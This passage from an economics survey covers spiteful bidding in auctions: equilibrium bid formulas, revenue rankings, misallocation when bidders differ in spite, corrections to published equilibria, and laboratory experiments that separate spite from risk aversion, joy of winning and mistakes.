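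Brandt and colleagues find that first-price and second-price auctions earn the same only if bidders are wholly selfish or wholly malicious. Vetsikas and Jennings (2007), in *Outperforming the Competition in Multi-Unit Sealed Bid Auctions*, give formulas that cover the malicious extreme. In a first-price auction, malicious bidders bid their full values, so the seller receives the highest value. In a second-price auction with uniform values, each bids halfway between her value and the maximum. The loser's bid sets the price, and it equals the winner's average value given the loser's value. The seller therefore takes the entire surplus on average, as in the first-price auction, and the two formats earn the same.

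For α up to 1, the ranking holds for any smooth distribution of values, not just the uniform one, and for any number of bidders. Morgan and colleagues show this by adapting a proof by Goeree and Turner. They write each format's revenue as a weighted average of the possible values. The second-price auction puts less weight on values below a certain point and more on values above it, so its average cannot be lower. *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders* (Tang and Sandholm, 2012) gives a shorter proof for two bidders with uniform values, using a version of revenue equivalence that allows for spite.

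Risk aversion produces the opposite ranking. In the example, the first-price auction would earn 5.33 at ρ = 1/2, the same as at α = 1, but the second-price auction would still earn 4, compared with 6.67 at α = 1. Higher revenue from second-price auctions would therefore be evidence against risk aversion as the only departure from the standard model, but it would not show that bidders were spiteful. The second-price auction also earns more in Maasland and Onderstal's model, where losers benefit from a high price whatever the winner's surplus. To distinguish that motive from spite, a seller would need to know whether first-price revenue was above or below its level with selfish bidders, because spite raises it and the externality in their model lowers it.

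When several items are for sale, the ranking can reverse even if bidders are equally spiteful. Vetsikas and Jennings study auctions of identical items in which each bidder needs only one and all winners pay the same price, either the highest losing bid or the lowest winning bid. With one item, these are the second-price and first-price rules. With two or more items, the lowest winner under the lowest-winning-bid rule also sets the price for the other winners, so strong spite can push a bidder to bid above her value. With two items, their formulas give equal revenue under both rules at α = 1 and higher revenue under the lowest-winning-bid rule when α is above 1.

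None of the four standard formats maximizes the seller's revenue when bidders are spiteful. Tang and Sandholm derive the auction that does. In it, bidders pay even if the seller keeps the item, much like the firms that paid to keep a patent from a rival, and losers sometimes receive a subsidy when the item is sold.

### When bidders know each other's values

Sharma and Sandholm also consider a first-price auction in which A and B know that their values are 5 and 10, again with α = 0.1. As in the sealed second-price auction, any price between about 5.5 and 9.5 can be an equilibrium, because at those prices A would rather lose and B would rather win. For example, if A bids just under 8 and B bids 8, A doesn't want to outbid B, and B would lose an item he still wants if he bid less than A.

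Sharma and Sandholm call this a bargaining problem, because B prefers a price near 5.5 and A prefers one near 9.5. The open formats settle which price results. The English auction ends near 9.5, as described earlier. In the Dutch auction, A might like to threaten to stop the clock at 8, but when it reached 8 she would rather let it run than buy at a loss of 3, so B can wait until about 5.5.

The higher prices also seem doubtful in the sealed auction. Once B has chosen his bid, A's bid has no effect on what B pays. For A, bidding 8 is never better than bidding about 5.5, and it is worse if B has bid less than 8. The higher prices therefore depend on B expecting a bid that A has no good reason to make. If bidders rule out such bids, the sealed auction has the same outcome as the Dutch auction.

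Brandt and colleagues find that revealing the bidders' values raises revenue in first-price auctions and lowers it in second-price auctions. The low end of the range fits both results. With values uniform between 0 and 12 and α = 0.1, the low end averages 4.36, compared with 4.19 in a first-price auction and 4.67 in a second-price auction when values are private.

This problem can arise even when bidders don't know each other's exact values. In another of Sharma and Sandholm's examples, two bidders have different values, each either 50, 100 or 200, and each bidder knows only her own. At α = 0.1, all three types bid almost the same amount, and any amount between about 59 and 89 can be an equilibrium. The formula for b(v) avoids this because it assumes a continuous range of possible values. A rival's value could then always be just above or just below one's own, so each bid depends on the bids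 made at nearby values.

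## Bidders who differ in spite: wrong winners and lost value

When bidders are equally spiteful, their spite only moves money from them to the seller. But when one bidder is more spiteful than another, the item sometimes goes to someone who values it less, and part of its potential value is lost.

### One spiteful bidder and one selfish one

Suppose A has spite coefficient α, B is selfish, and both values are uniform between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, B bids his value whatever A does, so A only needs to find her best reply to a truthful rival.

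As before, a slightly higher bid makes B pay more when he wins but may win A the item at a loss. If her value is v, raising her bid from b by a small amount ε gains her αε(1 − b) in the first way and costs her ε(b − v) in the second. Outbidding B at that point does him no harm, because his value is about b. Her best bid therefore satisfies α(1 − b) = b − v, or

b = (v + α)/(1 + α).

The wrong bidder wins when B's value lies between v and b. The width of this gap is α(1 − v)/(1 + α), which is also the probability that B's value falls inside it. When that happens, the value lost averages half the width, so the expected loss is half the width squared. Since (1 − v)² averages 1/3, the expected loss over all values of v is

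α²/[6(1 + α)²].

At α = 1 the wrong bidder wins a quarter of the time and the expected loss is 1/24. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so this is 6.25% of the attainable value. At α = 0.1 the wrong bidder wins about 4.5% of the time, but the loss is only 0.2% of the attainable value, because the two values are close together whenever A's small overbid changes the winner. As α grows without limit, A's bid approaches 1 whatever her value, so she almost always wins and the loss approaches a quarter of the attainable value.

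A's surplus falls by exactly the amount of value lost, because she pays B's full value for an item worth less to her. B's losses all go to the seller. At α = 1 they average 1/8 and raise the seller's revenue from 1/3 to 11/24. If B also had α = 1, the seller would earn 5/9 and no value would be lost, because the waste comes from the difference in spite. These figures are calculated from the model, not measured in a real auction.

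### The same bids from a part-owner

A bidder who is not spiteful can have the same bid function as a spiteful one if she already owns part of what is for sale. Singh (1995), in *Takeover Bidding with Toeholds*, considers a shareholder with a fraction θ of a company's shares who bids against an outsider with none. If the shareholder loses, she sells her shares at the outsider's price, so each unit added to the price brings her θ. If she wins, she buys only the remaining shares, and her gain over losing at the same price is her value minus that price. With uniform values, her best limit in an ascending auction is (v + θ)/(1 + θ), the formula above with θ in place of α.

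Singh calls the result the "owner's curse", because a shareholder who wins at a price above her value has overpaid, and she knew beforehand that she would. Burkart (1995), in *Initial shareholdings and overbidding in takeover contests*, also finds that a part-owner overbids, that the company can go to the wrong bidder, and that the winner can lose money. Singh mentions that initial stakes averaged about 10% in one set of takeovers. By the formula for lost value, a stake of that size would waste about 0.2% of the attainable value.

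### True and expressed spite

If B is spiteful too, his best bid depends on A's, so both bid functions have to be found together. Sharma and Sandholm do this for two bidders with uniform values, assuming that each knows the other's spite coefficient.

In a first-price auction they look for an equilibrium in which each bidder bids a fixed fraction of value, r_A for A and r_B for B. A's best reply is

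r_A = 1/[2 − α_A(1/r_B − 1)].

The term 1/r_B − 1 is B's surplus per unit of his bid. When B shades more, A destroys more surplus by outbidding him, so she bids higher. A very spiteful B shades little, which gives A less reason to raise her bid. In a second-price auction, as noted earlier, outbidding a spiteful B may save him from a loss.

Solving for both fractions at once gives the equal-spite formula, but with A's true coefficient replaced by what Sharma and Sandholm call her expressed spite:

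expressed α_A = α_A × (1 − α_B)/(1 − α_A).

A bidder with a true spite coefficient of 0.5 expresses a coefficient of 1 against a selfish rival, 0.5 against an equally spiteful one, and 0.1 against a rival whose coefficient is 0.9. The more spiteful bidder therefore exaggerates her spite, and the less spiteful one understates his. Sharma and Sandholm find the same mapping for all four standard auction formats.

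Sharma and Sandholm give an example of a wrong winner in a first-price auction. A has a value of 0.7 and α = 0.7, and B has a value of 0.9 and α = 0.1. (They use the opposite letters.) The expressed coefficients are 2.1 for A and about 0.03 for B, so A bids 0.53, B bids 0.46, and A wins even though B has the higher value.

### Where the formula fails

Under the formula, A bids about 76% of her value and B about 51% of his, so A bids up to 0.76 and B only up to 0.51. If A's value is above about 0.67, she can lower her bid to 0.51 and still win every time while paying less, so these bids are not an equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues prove that a selfish, risk-neutral bidder should likewise never bid more than the highest bid a rival might make. The error arises because the derivation lets A's probability of winning keep rising past 1 as her bid increases.

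Simply capping A's bids does not repair the equilibrium. If many of her high-value types bid 0.51, B can beat all of them by bidding slightly more, so his bids change as well. The two bidders must end up with the same highest bid. Write x(b) and y(b) for the values at which A and B bid b. The first-order conditions are

y′(b) × [(x − b) + α_A(y − b)] = y

x′(b) × [(y − b) + α_B(x − b)] = x,

where x and y are both 0 at a bid of 0 and both 1 at the common highest bid.

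It is no surprise that equilibria have no simple solution when bidders differ in spite. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) notes that first-price auctions rarely have closed-form equilibria when bidders draw values from different distributions, even if all are selfish. Bichler and colleagues computed equilibria for bidders with unequal risk aversion and also found bid functions that were not straight lines.

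A numerical solution for α_A = 0.7 and α_B = 0.1 gives a common highest bid of about 0.59. In Sharma and Sandholm's example, B now bids about 0.52 at a value of 0.9 and A bids about 0.44 at a value of 0.7, so B, who has the higher value, wins after all. Their general point still holds when the values are closer. If B's value is 0.75, he bids about 0.42 and loses to A, whose value is only 0.7.

In a second-price auction, the problem occurs at the bottom of the range. With the same two coefficients, A bids at least 0.40 under the formula even if the item is worth nothing to her, while a B with a value of 0 bids 0.03. But because B is slightly spiteful, he could raise his bid to just under 0.40 to make A pay more, with no risk of winning. Any B with a value below about 0.38 would gain by doing this, so the two bidders' lowest bids have to be equal here. The formula for expressed spite is exact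 when one bidder is spiteful and the other is selfish, because a selfish B doesn't care what A pays.

When both bidders are spiteful, but unequally, bids only approach the formula, at the lowest values in a first-price auction and at the highest values in a second-price auction. The exaggeration also holds only partly. In the first-price example, A bids more than she would against an equally spiteful rival if her value is below about 0.7, and less if it is above. At a value of 1, she bids 0.59 instead of 0.63. In both formats, she still bids more than B would at the same value, except where the two bid functions meet, so the bidder with the lower value can still win.

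Sharma and Sandholm also report simulations in which bidders who could infer each other's expressed spite converged quickly to the predicted coefficients. But these bidders adjusted by the same formula, so the simulations don't show whether a bidder would do better by abandoning it.

### Does the revenue ranking reverse?

Sharma and Sandholm conclude that the first-price auction can raise more revenue than the second-price auction when bidders' spite is very unequal, reversing the usual ranking. For spite coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, they report revenue of 0.63 in the first-price auction and 0.49 in the second-price.

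The same mistake at the edges affects both numbers. At a value of 1, the more spiteful bidder bids 0.90 in the first-price auction, and the revenue formula uses 1.79 as her probability of winning. If the two bidders made the bids that Sharma and Sandholm derive, the seller would earn 0.50 in the first-price auction and 0.46 in the second-price auction. This still reverses the usual ranking, but only slightly, and the bids are not an equilibrium. Numerical solutions in which the bidders' highest bids match in the first-price auction and their lowest bids match in the second-price auction give revenues of about 0.41 and 0.50. The second-price auction then earns more, as usual, and both revenues are very close to the 0.40 and 0.50 that two bidders with α = 0.5 would produce.

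This removes the evidence for the reversal in that example, though it doesn't prove that second-price auctions earn more for every pair of coefficients. The official record of Sharma and Sandholm's paper shows no correction, and its abstract still says that the ranking may reverse. Aradhye and colleagues repeated the finding in their December 2025 literature review.

The case of one selfish bidder and one with α = 1 allows a second check. Under Sharma and Sandholm's formula for the first-price auction, the spiteful bidder would bid her entire value, up to 1, against a rival who never bids more than 0.5. The table uses the numerical solution instead. The second-price figures are exact apart from rounding.

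| Expected amount | Both selfish, either format | A has α = 1, second-price | A has α = 1, first-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's revenue | 0.333 | 0.458 | 0.42 |
| A's own surplus | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.12 |
| B's surplus | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.12 |
| Value lost | 0 | 0.042 | 0.007 |

The second-price auction again earns more than the first-price auction, but it wastes about six times as much value. It also leaves B with much less, about 0.04 compared with 0.12 in the first-price auction. A seller who wants the item to go to the bidder who can use it best, as a government selling licences may, could reasonably prefer the first-price format here despite the lower revenue.

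In the first-price auction, A's bid function has to meet B's at both ends of the range, so the wrong bidder is most likely to win when values are in the middle. For example, A with a value of 0.42 bids the same as B with a value of 0.59. In the second-price auction, the gap is widest at A's lowest values. Sharma and Sandholm's conclusion that high-value bidders are the ones at risk in first-price auctions depends on the uncapped bids.

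A reversal with a firmer basis comes from takeovers, where the company may be worth roughly the same to every buyer but each can only estimate its value. *Toeholds and Takeovers* (Bulow, Huang and Klemperer, 1998) studies two bidders who already own unequal stakes in such a company. The larger owner bids aggressively in an ascending auction. If her rival wins, he is then more likely to have overestimated the company, so he bids more cautiously, which makes it safer for her to bid higher still. The cautious bidder usually sets the price, and when the stakes are small and unequal, the ascending auction earns less on average than the first-price auction.

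When values are private, this chain never starts, because a rival without a stake still bids his own value. Bulow and colleagues therefore describe the effect of small stakes as minor in that setting, and Singh finds that the seller does strictly worse with a first-price auction. A spiteful bidder might well deter her rivals in the same way when an item has a shared value, but Bulow and colleagues derive the result only for shareholders.

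### Spite toward particular rivals

If bidders resent only some of their rivals, the risk of a wrong winner depends on how evenly the resentment is spread.

Suppose A resents B, B resents C and C resents A, each with α = 1. In the model of *Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes*, each bids three-quarters of their value in a first-price auction with uniform values, compared with two-thirds if all were selfish. Although no resentment is mutual, each bidder resents exactly one rival by the same amount, so all three use the same bid function and the bidder with the highest value wins. Their maximum possible bids are equal, so the problem at the edges does not arise.

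Sharma and Sandholm give a more general formula for first-price auctions that lets each bidder have a different spite coefficient for each rival. For the ring of three, it also gives bids of three-quarters of value. The formula gives less weight to spite toward a rival who bids aggressively, because he has less surplus to lose. But if only A is spiteful, and only toward B, it has her bid 80% of her value while the other two bid at most two-thirds, so she could again win with a lower bid.

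*Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes* opens with a notice that its original version, from 2009, contained a "fatal error" and that the corrected results are much weaker. The results for evenly spread spite still hold, but one of the other remaining results, for bidders whose friendships are unequal, fails for values near the top of the range. For example, two bidders may have uniform values, with one selfish and the other gaining half of any surplus the selfish one makes. In the stated equilibrium, the selfish bidder bids up to 0.5 and the friend never bids more than 0.4, so a selfish bidder with a value above 0.8 pays more than he needs to.

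An open auction lets a bidder target her spite more precisely. Suppose A has a value of 0.4 and resents only C, with α = 0.5, while B and C are selfish. In a sealed second-price auction, A must choose one bid without knowing which rival she will face, so her effective coefficient is only 0.25 and her best bid is 0.52.

For the English auction, Sharma and Sandholm propose that a bidder stay in until the price passes both her own value and the most she would bid against any remaining rival alone. A's limit is 0.6 while C is active and 0.4 once he has dropped out. If B's value is 0.5 and C's is 0.9, B drops out at 0.5, A continues to 0.6, and C pays 0.6. If their values are swapped, C drops out at 0.5, A drops out immediately after, and B pays 0.5. Staying in while both rivals are active costs A nothing, because she can't win until both have dropped out.

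The price a bidder pays can therefore depend on who resents him. *Bidding among Friends and Enemies with Symmetric Information* (Ettinger, 2010) studies bidders who have the same information and care about the price the winner pays. If they care equally about that price no matter who wins, their concern changes the outcome of a second-price auction but not of a first-price auction. If how much they care depends on which rival pays, it changes the outcome of both, and the effect is stronger in the second-price auction.

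## Laboratory tests: how much overbidding is spite

Experimenters have to infer bidders' motives from their bids, whereas theorists assume a spite coefficient and derive the bids from it. In a typical laboratory auction, the experimenter tells each participant what a fictitious item is worth to him and pays the winner his value minus the price. She can therefore calculate how far each bid is from the selfish equilibrium, which nobody can do in a real auction. Most experimenters also keep participants anonymous and match them with new rivals each round, so bidders have no reason to consider future competition with the same rival. Such experiments can detect a taste for spite, but not the commercial motive of a company that will meet its rival again.

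The amount of overbidding varies across experiments. Nishimura, Cason and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions*, cite one study in which 58% to 67% of second-price bids were above value, and several others in which participants mostly bid their values.

### Rival explanations

Risk aversion raises first-price bids, as spite does, but it cannot explain second-price bids above value. Risk aversion should lower bids in third-price auctions, but *Spite vs. risk* reports that participants in an experiment by Kagel and Levin bid more than risk-neutral bidders would.

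Joy of winning is extra satisfaction from the win itself. If winning is worth 5 to a bidder beyond the value of the item, she bids as though her value were 5 higher. This affects every format, and in a second-price auction she overbids by 5 whatever she knows about her rivals.

Some bidders may misunderstand the auction. Raising a bid in a second-price auction improves the chance of winning and often leaves the price unchanged, so it can seem free. *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions* (Georganas, Levin and McGee, 2016) models bidders who know that higher bids bring both gains and losses, but who overestimate the extra chance of winning or underestimate the losses. Bidders may learn slowly, because many overbids cost nothing. Still, mistakes should become rarer with practice, and they should be rare in English auctions, where a bidder can watch the price pass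 her value. *Spite vs. risk* mentions an experiment in which English auction bids quickly settled at the selfish equilibrium, whereas the spite model predicts that the last two bidders will keep bidding past their values. The values in that experiment were related to one another, though, so it did not quite test the spite model.

A fourth candidate explanation is anticipated regret. A first-price bidder who loses may learn that the item sold for less than it was worth to her, and wish she had bid more. If she expects this regret, she bids higher. A second-price bidder who bids her value has nothing to regret, because no other bid would have earned her more. The evidence is mixed even for first-price auctions. *Spite vs. risk* cites a large-sample study by Katuscak and colleagues that did not reproduce the original finding.

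| Explanation | First-price bids | Second-price bids, values private | Second-price bids after learning that a rival's value is higher | Second-price bids against a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spite | Higher | Above value | Rise towards the rival's value | At value |
| Risk aversion | Higher | At value | At value | At value |
| Joy of winning | Higher | Above value | No change | Above value |
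| Mistakes | Higher or lower | Above or below value, less often with practice | No change | Above or below value |
| Anticipated regret | Higher | At value | At value | At value |

The last two columns separate spite from the other motives best, and experimenters have built most of their tests around them.

### What bidders know about their rivals

Andreoni, Che and Kim (2007), in *Asymmetric information about rivals' types in standard auctions*, had groups of four bid in three auctions. Each bidder's value was a whole number up to 100 and stayed the same in all three. In the first auction, each bidder knew only her own value. She learned one rival's value before the second and the values of all three rivals before the third. Nobody saw any results until all three auctions were over. Eighty students took part, half in first-price auctions and half in second-price auctions, and each played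 30 rounds in changing groups.

A selfish second-price bidder should ignore all this information and bid her value every time. The table shows what the participants did.

| What a second-price bidder knows | Bids at value | Bids above value | Bids below value | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own value only | 77.3% | 14.5% | 8.8% | 56.3 |
| One rival's value | 66.4% | 21.7% | 11.9% | 58.6 |
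| All values | 58.4% | 25.1% | 16.5% | 60.7 |

The average price would have been 56.5 if everyone had bid truthfully. So when bidders knew only their own values, overbidding and underbidding cancelled out, and the seller earned almost exactly what selfish bidders would have paid.

The extra overbidding in the second auction came from participants who had learned that their rival's value was higher than their own. Their rate of overbidding rose from 13.8%, when they knew only their own values, to 31.6%. Among those who learned that they had the higher value, the rate fell slightly, from 14.2% to 11.9%. The same people bid with the same values in both auctions, so differences in character or ability between the groups cannot explain the change.

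Many of the overbids were also carefully placed just below the leader's value. When trailing bidders overbid, they bid exactly one unit below that value 19% of the time and two to five units below it another 17% of the time. One participant overbid in 70% of the auctions in which he trailed, and 94% of those bids were one unit below the leader's value. Eight of the 40 participants never overbid when trailing. In a questionnaire afterwards, 24 participants said they had bid above their value at some point, and 12 of them gave reducing the winner's earnings as their reason, without anyone suggesting it.

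Andreoni and colleagues also argue that joy of winning can explain at most about 10% of the overbids, because the rest did not exceed the leader's value. But joy of winning can also produce overbids below the leader's value, so this limit does not follow. A bidder who values the item at 60 and winning itself at 5 bids 65, and if the leader's value is 80, her bid falls among the other 90%. She would bid 65 whether or not she knew the leader's value, however. The increase in overbidding when bidders knew that value, and the cluster of bids just below it, are therefore much better evidence against joy of winning.

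Practice did not remove the overbidding. When bidders knew all the values, they overbid 25.1% of the time overall and 25.3% in the last ten rounds. Underbidding fell from 16.5% overall to 12.3% in those last rounds, and it almost vanished when bidders knew only their own values, which suggests much of it was a mistake. Spite does not readily explain why underbidding was more common when bidders knew more of the values. The three auctions always came in the same order, so some participants may just have taken less care over their third bid on the same item.

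The first-price half of the experiment suggests that bidders overbid because of risk aversion rather than spite. Bidders who knew only their own values bid about 80% of them, compared with 75% in the selfish, risk-neutral equilibrium. Either a risk-aversion parameter ρ of 3/4 or a spite coefficient α of 1/3 would produce this. The two explanations make different predictions when bidders know all the values. The bidder with the highest value, the leader, can then win for certain by bidding just above the second-highest value, so risk aversion should have no effect, but a spiteful runner-up should still overbid. If the top two values are 80 and 60, a runner-up with α = 1/3 would rather buy the item at any price below 65 than let the leader have it at that price, so the leader would have to bid about 65 to win. The leaders' bids instead followed the second-highest value almost one for one, and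 only 8% of runners-up bid above their own values.

In *Understanding overbidding in second price auctions*, Cooper and Fang (2008) gave each of two bidders an imprecise signal of the other's value. Bidders made small and medium overbids more often when they believed the two values were similar, and large overbids more often when they believed their rival's value was much higher. The first pattern fits a version of joy of winning, since a small overbid is most likely to change the winner when values are close. The second fits spite, because a bidder whose value is far below her rival's can raise the price a lot with little risk of winning at a loss. Both motives may therefore affect bids in the same auctions, and one cannot tell from an average overbid how much each contributes.

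### Retaliation by the high-value bidder

A bidder who expects a spiteful rival can punish him by letting him win. Nishimura and colleagues build this into a model in which two bidders know each other's values. Say that H values the item at 800 yen and L at 700, and that bids rise in steps of 10. H treats a bid of 700 from L as neutral and anything above it as hostile. If L bids x and H bids just low enough to lose, L pays nearly x for an item worth 700 to him. H enjoys this more the larger L's loss is and the more hostile L's bid was, so the two effects multiply, and losing is worth roughly

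γ × (x − 700)²/110

to H. Here γ measures how strongly H reciprocates, and 110 is the gap between the values plus one bidding step. Winning is worth 800 − x.

When γ = 2 and L bids 740, H gets 60 from winning and about 29 from losing, so she wins. If L bids 760, she gets only 40 from winning and about 65 from losing, so she lets him have the item. She switches at about 752, so 750 is the highest bid L can make without having to buy the item. The equilibria that Nishimura and colleagues derive range from L bidding 700 and H 710 to L bidding 750 and H 760. An H with a fixed spite coefficient of 0.3, who does not respond to provocation, would keep outbidding L until his bid reached about 777. The threat of retaliation therefore gives L a reason to limit his bid.

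In an ascending auction, H can see L's hostility as the price climbs past 700. The model measures that hostility relative to what H can still gain, which shrinks as the price rises. At a price of 720, the 110 in the formula becomes 90, and H's switching point falls from 752 to 748. This lowers the highest equilibrium price on the 10-yen scale from 750 to 740. A fixed spite coefficient would give the same upper limit in both formats. If bidders do not know each other's values, the model predicts truthful bidding because a bidder cannot tell that she is behind, whereas Morgan and colleagues' model predicts overbidding.

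To test these predictions, Nishimura and colleagues ran two-bidder auctions with 84 students at Shinshu University in Japan. In some auctions, one bidder had a value of 700 yen and the other 800, and both bidders knew both values. In others, the values were random numbers between 500 and 800, and each bidder knew only her own.

When bidders knew both values, the bidder whose value was 700 overbid 47% of the time in the sealed auction, compared with 20% for the bidder whose value was 800. Of the 84 participants, 39 overbid in at least half of the auctions when they had the lower value. When values were private, bids were on average within 1% of value, and overbidding was no more common among those with the lower value.

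The comparison of formats gives some support to the retaliation model. The low-value bidder was more likely to go above 700 in the ascending auction (58% against 49%), but less likely to go to 750 or beyond (22% against 34%). Participants in the ascending auction seem to have been willing to push the price up a little but reluctant to push it far.

There is little evidence that high-value bidders retaliated. They did not bid significantly less when they knew the values than when they didn't. Average prices also did not differ significantly between the formats unless the analysis excluded prices of 710 or less, in which case sealed prices were about 11 yen higher. Another test found that low-value bidders bid significantly more when they knew the values, but only among the 39 frequent overbidders. The researchers had selected these bidders because they overbid in that condition, so the test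 was nearly circular.

### Harm without cost or risk

A bidder who knows her rival's value still does not know his bid, so overbidding carries some risk. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, removed the risk with a two-stage auction. Bidders in groups of three submitted initial bids, learned the highest of them, and then submitted final bids no lower than their initial ones. The highest final bidder won and paid the second-highest final bid. The losers could then buy an identical item at a fixed price.

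Suppose the highest initial bid is 100 and a participant has bid 60. If she raises her bid to 99, she cannot win, because the highest bidder cannot lower his bid, but she can make him pay up to 39 more. She gains no money by doing so, and she cannot be taking revenge, since she has no way of knowing whether anyone raised the price against her in an earlier auction.

The 48 students at Maastricht University each took part in 16 auctions, making 768 final bids in total. In 383 cases the final bid was below the highest initial bid, so the bidder was not trying to win and could choose whether to do harm. For each of these, Kimbrough and Reiss divided the actual increase in the bid by the largest increase that avoided winning. Nearly 70% of the resulting ratios were either zero (no harm) or one (the maximum). Of the 45 participants who had an opportunity to be spiteful, 5 did the maximum harm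 every time and 6 never did any. Thirteen did the maximum at least half the time. The amount of money at stake for the victim made no measurable difference.

The α formula predicts these two extremes even if everyone's spite is weak, so they don't show that people are either harmless or vicious. When a bidder can harm her rival without lowering her own payoff, she gains by bidding 99 whether her α is 0.01 or 1. Only a bidder with α = 0 has no reason to do so. The experiment therefore measures how common spite is, but we can learn little from it about how strong that spite is. It also detects the milder spite that Aradhye and colleagues study, in which a bidder harms her rival only when this doesn't lower her own payoff.

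Participants may have had other reasons for raising a losing bid. One who had started below her value might have decided to bid her full value, since this also cost her nothing. Kimbrough and Reiss plotted final bids against values and against the fixed price, and neither seemed to explain the bids. Spitefulness also rose during the experiment, by about 0.02 per auction on a scale from zero to one. Confusion should have faded instead, although participants may have needed time to notice that they could raise the price safely.

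### Human and computer opponents

Bidders who overbid to hurt a rival should stop when they cannot hurt anyone. Bartling and Netzer (2014), in *An Externality-Robust Auction*, tested this with 272 participants in Zurich. In two-bidder second-price auctions, 70 participants bid against each other and 64 bid against a computer. The rest bid against either a person or a computer in a new auction format, designed so that no bidder could affect another's expected payoff.

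Bartling and Netzer matched the human and computer versions closely. The computer used bids that people had made in an earlier session, and participants knew this. Each person who faced the computer received the same sequence of values and opposing bids as someone in the human sessions. The main difference was that bidding against the computer did not affect anyone else's earnings.

Against people, bids averaged 5.1 points above value, or about 10% of the average value of 50.5. Against the computer, the average overbid was 1.9 points, or about 4%. Overbidding was therefore 3.2 points lower against the computer, a drop of a little over three-fifths.

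Bartling and Netzer use their new format to test whether people bid differently against humans and computers in the second-price auction because they enjoy beating a person more than a machine. In the new format, a bidder can still beat a human opponent but cannot harm him by overbidding. If the pleasure of beating a person had caused the difference, it should have appeared here too, but average bids were close to value against both people and computers.

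The remaining 4% cannot be spite towards a rival, so something else must raise second-price bids, presumably against human opponents too. Attributing all of the 10% to spite would therefore overstate its effect by more than half.

Joy of winning may explain the remainder. After the auctions, participants could spend up to 20 points to beat a computer in a contest with no prize, and they spent about 8 on average. In the second-price auction against the computer, each point spent was associated with about 0.25 points of extra overbidding. For the average participant, that comes to 2 points, roughly the whole remainder. But this correlation doesn't establish that joy of winning caused the overbidding, and Bartling and Netzer acknowledge that some people may have spent points because they misunderstood the contest. Those who did worse on a reasoning test tended to spend more.

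Against a human opponent, participants overbid by 1.7 points less for each additional puzzle they solved on the reasoning test. Against the computer, the relation was much weaker and not statistically significant. If low scorers overbid because they did not understand the rules, the relation should have been about the same in both cases, since the rules were the same. Bartling and Netzer suggest that low scores are partly a proxy for spite, and cite experiments in which people with higher scores cooperated more or gave more away. This is plausible, and it means that a link between test scores and overbidding is not proof of confusion.

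### Measuring spite separately

In *Spite vs. risk*, Oliver Kirchkamp and Wladislaw Mill measured participants' spite and risk aversion before looking at how they bid. Of the 244 people they recruited in Jena, 138 took part in second-price all-pay auctions and 106 in first-price auctions. In the all-pay auction, the higher of two bidders wins, but both pay the lower bid. In this format, a risk-averse bidder should bid less than a risk-neutral one at every value, because she may have to pay her bid and get nothing, but a spiteful bidder should bid more unless her value is very high.

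Participants in the all-pay auction bid above the selfish, risk-neutral level at low and middle values and below it at high values, as expected of spiteful bidders. A model with spite (α of about 0.66) fitted the bids significantly better than one without it, while allowing for risk aversion did not improve the fit at all. However, the auction had only two bidders, and joy of winning could also have raised the bids.

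The separate measures of risk aversion and spite help with this problem. Kirchkamp and Mill measured risk aversion with a series of choices between lotteries. They measured spite with a questionnaire, a version of Kimbrough and Reiss's auction, and a task in which participants divided money between themselves and another person. One questionnaire item asked whether participants would deliberately slow down at a shop till if the person behind seemed to be rushing them. In the all-pay auction, participants with higher spite scores bid more and those who were more risk-averse bid less, as the theory predicts.

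In the first-price auction, participants overbid by an average of about 11.6 points on a scale of 100, but neither score predicted a participant's average overbid. An analysis of individual bids found that risk-averse participants raised their bids faster as their values rose, again as predicted. More spiteful participants raised theirs slightly more slowly, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The abstract of the 2021 published version mentions only the all-pay auction.

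The spite measures were also only weakly related to each other. The questionnaire had no significant correlation with either of the other two, and those two had a correlation of only 0.14. In the money-dividing task, only 18% of participants ever reduced the other person's payment, although half of the choices let them do so at no cost to themselves, and only 12% ever gave up money to do it. This is far less spite than Kimbrough and Reiss found among their bidders. Perhaps an auction makes people feel competitive, and raising the price someone pays feels less like taking their money than choosing a smaller payment for them does. Whatever the reason, a person's spite score seems to depend a good deal on how researchers measure it.

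### Sellers and other people's losses

In most laboratory auctions the seller is not a person, and any extra money from a higher price goes back to the experimenter. A bidder might hesitate to give a human seller extra money, particularly if she resented the seller's gain as well as her rival's. People would then overbid more in the laboratory than in real auctions. According to *Spite vs. risk*, Bartling, Gesche and Netzer examined this possibility in 2017 and found that spite towards the auctioneer did not drive their participants' bids.

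*An Experimental Study of Auctions with Externalities* (2025), by Park, Lee and colleagues, gives bidders a financial reason to care who wins. Three bidders know each other's values, and one of them causes a gain or a loss to the other two if he wins. When he would cause a loss, each of the others wants him to be outbid but would prefer that the other pay to do it. Participants bid above the equilibrium level, especially in second-price auctions, which raised more revenue than first-price auctions but gave the item to the wrong bidder more often. The equilibrium already accounts for the loss, so something else must have caused the overbidding, which could have been spite, joy of winning or mistakes.

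### The spite coefficients that the bids imply

To compare these experiments, we can calculate the α that would produce the observed overbidding if spite were its only cause and all bidders were equally spiteful. In a second-price auction with values spread evenly from 0 to 100, Morgan and colleagues' formula gives an average overbid of 50 × α/(1 + 2α), so Bartling and Netzer's 5.1 points correspond to an α of about 0.13. The table gives similar conversions for the other auctions with private values. These figures are rough calculations from the published averages, except the all-pay figure, which is Kirchkamp and Mill's own estimate.

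| Experiment | Format | Implied α |
|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and colleagues | Second-price | 0.01 |
| Bartling and Netzer | Second-price | 0.13 |
| Bartling and Netzer, after subtracting overbidding against the computer | Second-price | 0.07 |
| Andreoni and colleagues | First-price | 0.33 |
| *Spite vs. risk* | Second-price all-pay | 0.66 |
| *Spite vs. risk* | First-price | About 1.5 |

These numbers differ too much for spite to explain all overbidding, even within one experiment. Andreoni and colleagues drew all their participants from the same economics courses, yet the first-price bids imply about 30 times as much spite as the second-price bids. (If we ignore the underbids as mistakes, the second-price figure rises to 0.05, which is still far too low.) An α of 1.5 would mean that a typical student in Jena would give up a euro to cost a stranger 70 cents, but only 12% gave up anything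 in the money-dividing task. Most first-price overbidding must therefore have another cause, and risk aversion is the best-supported candidate.

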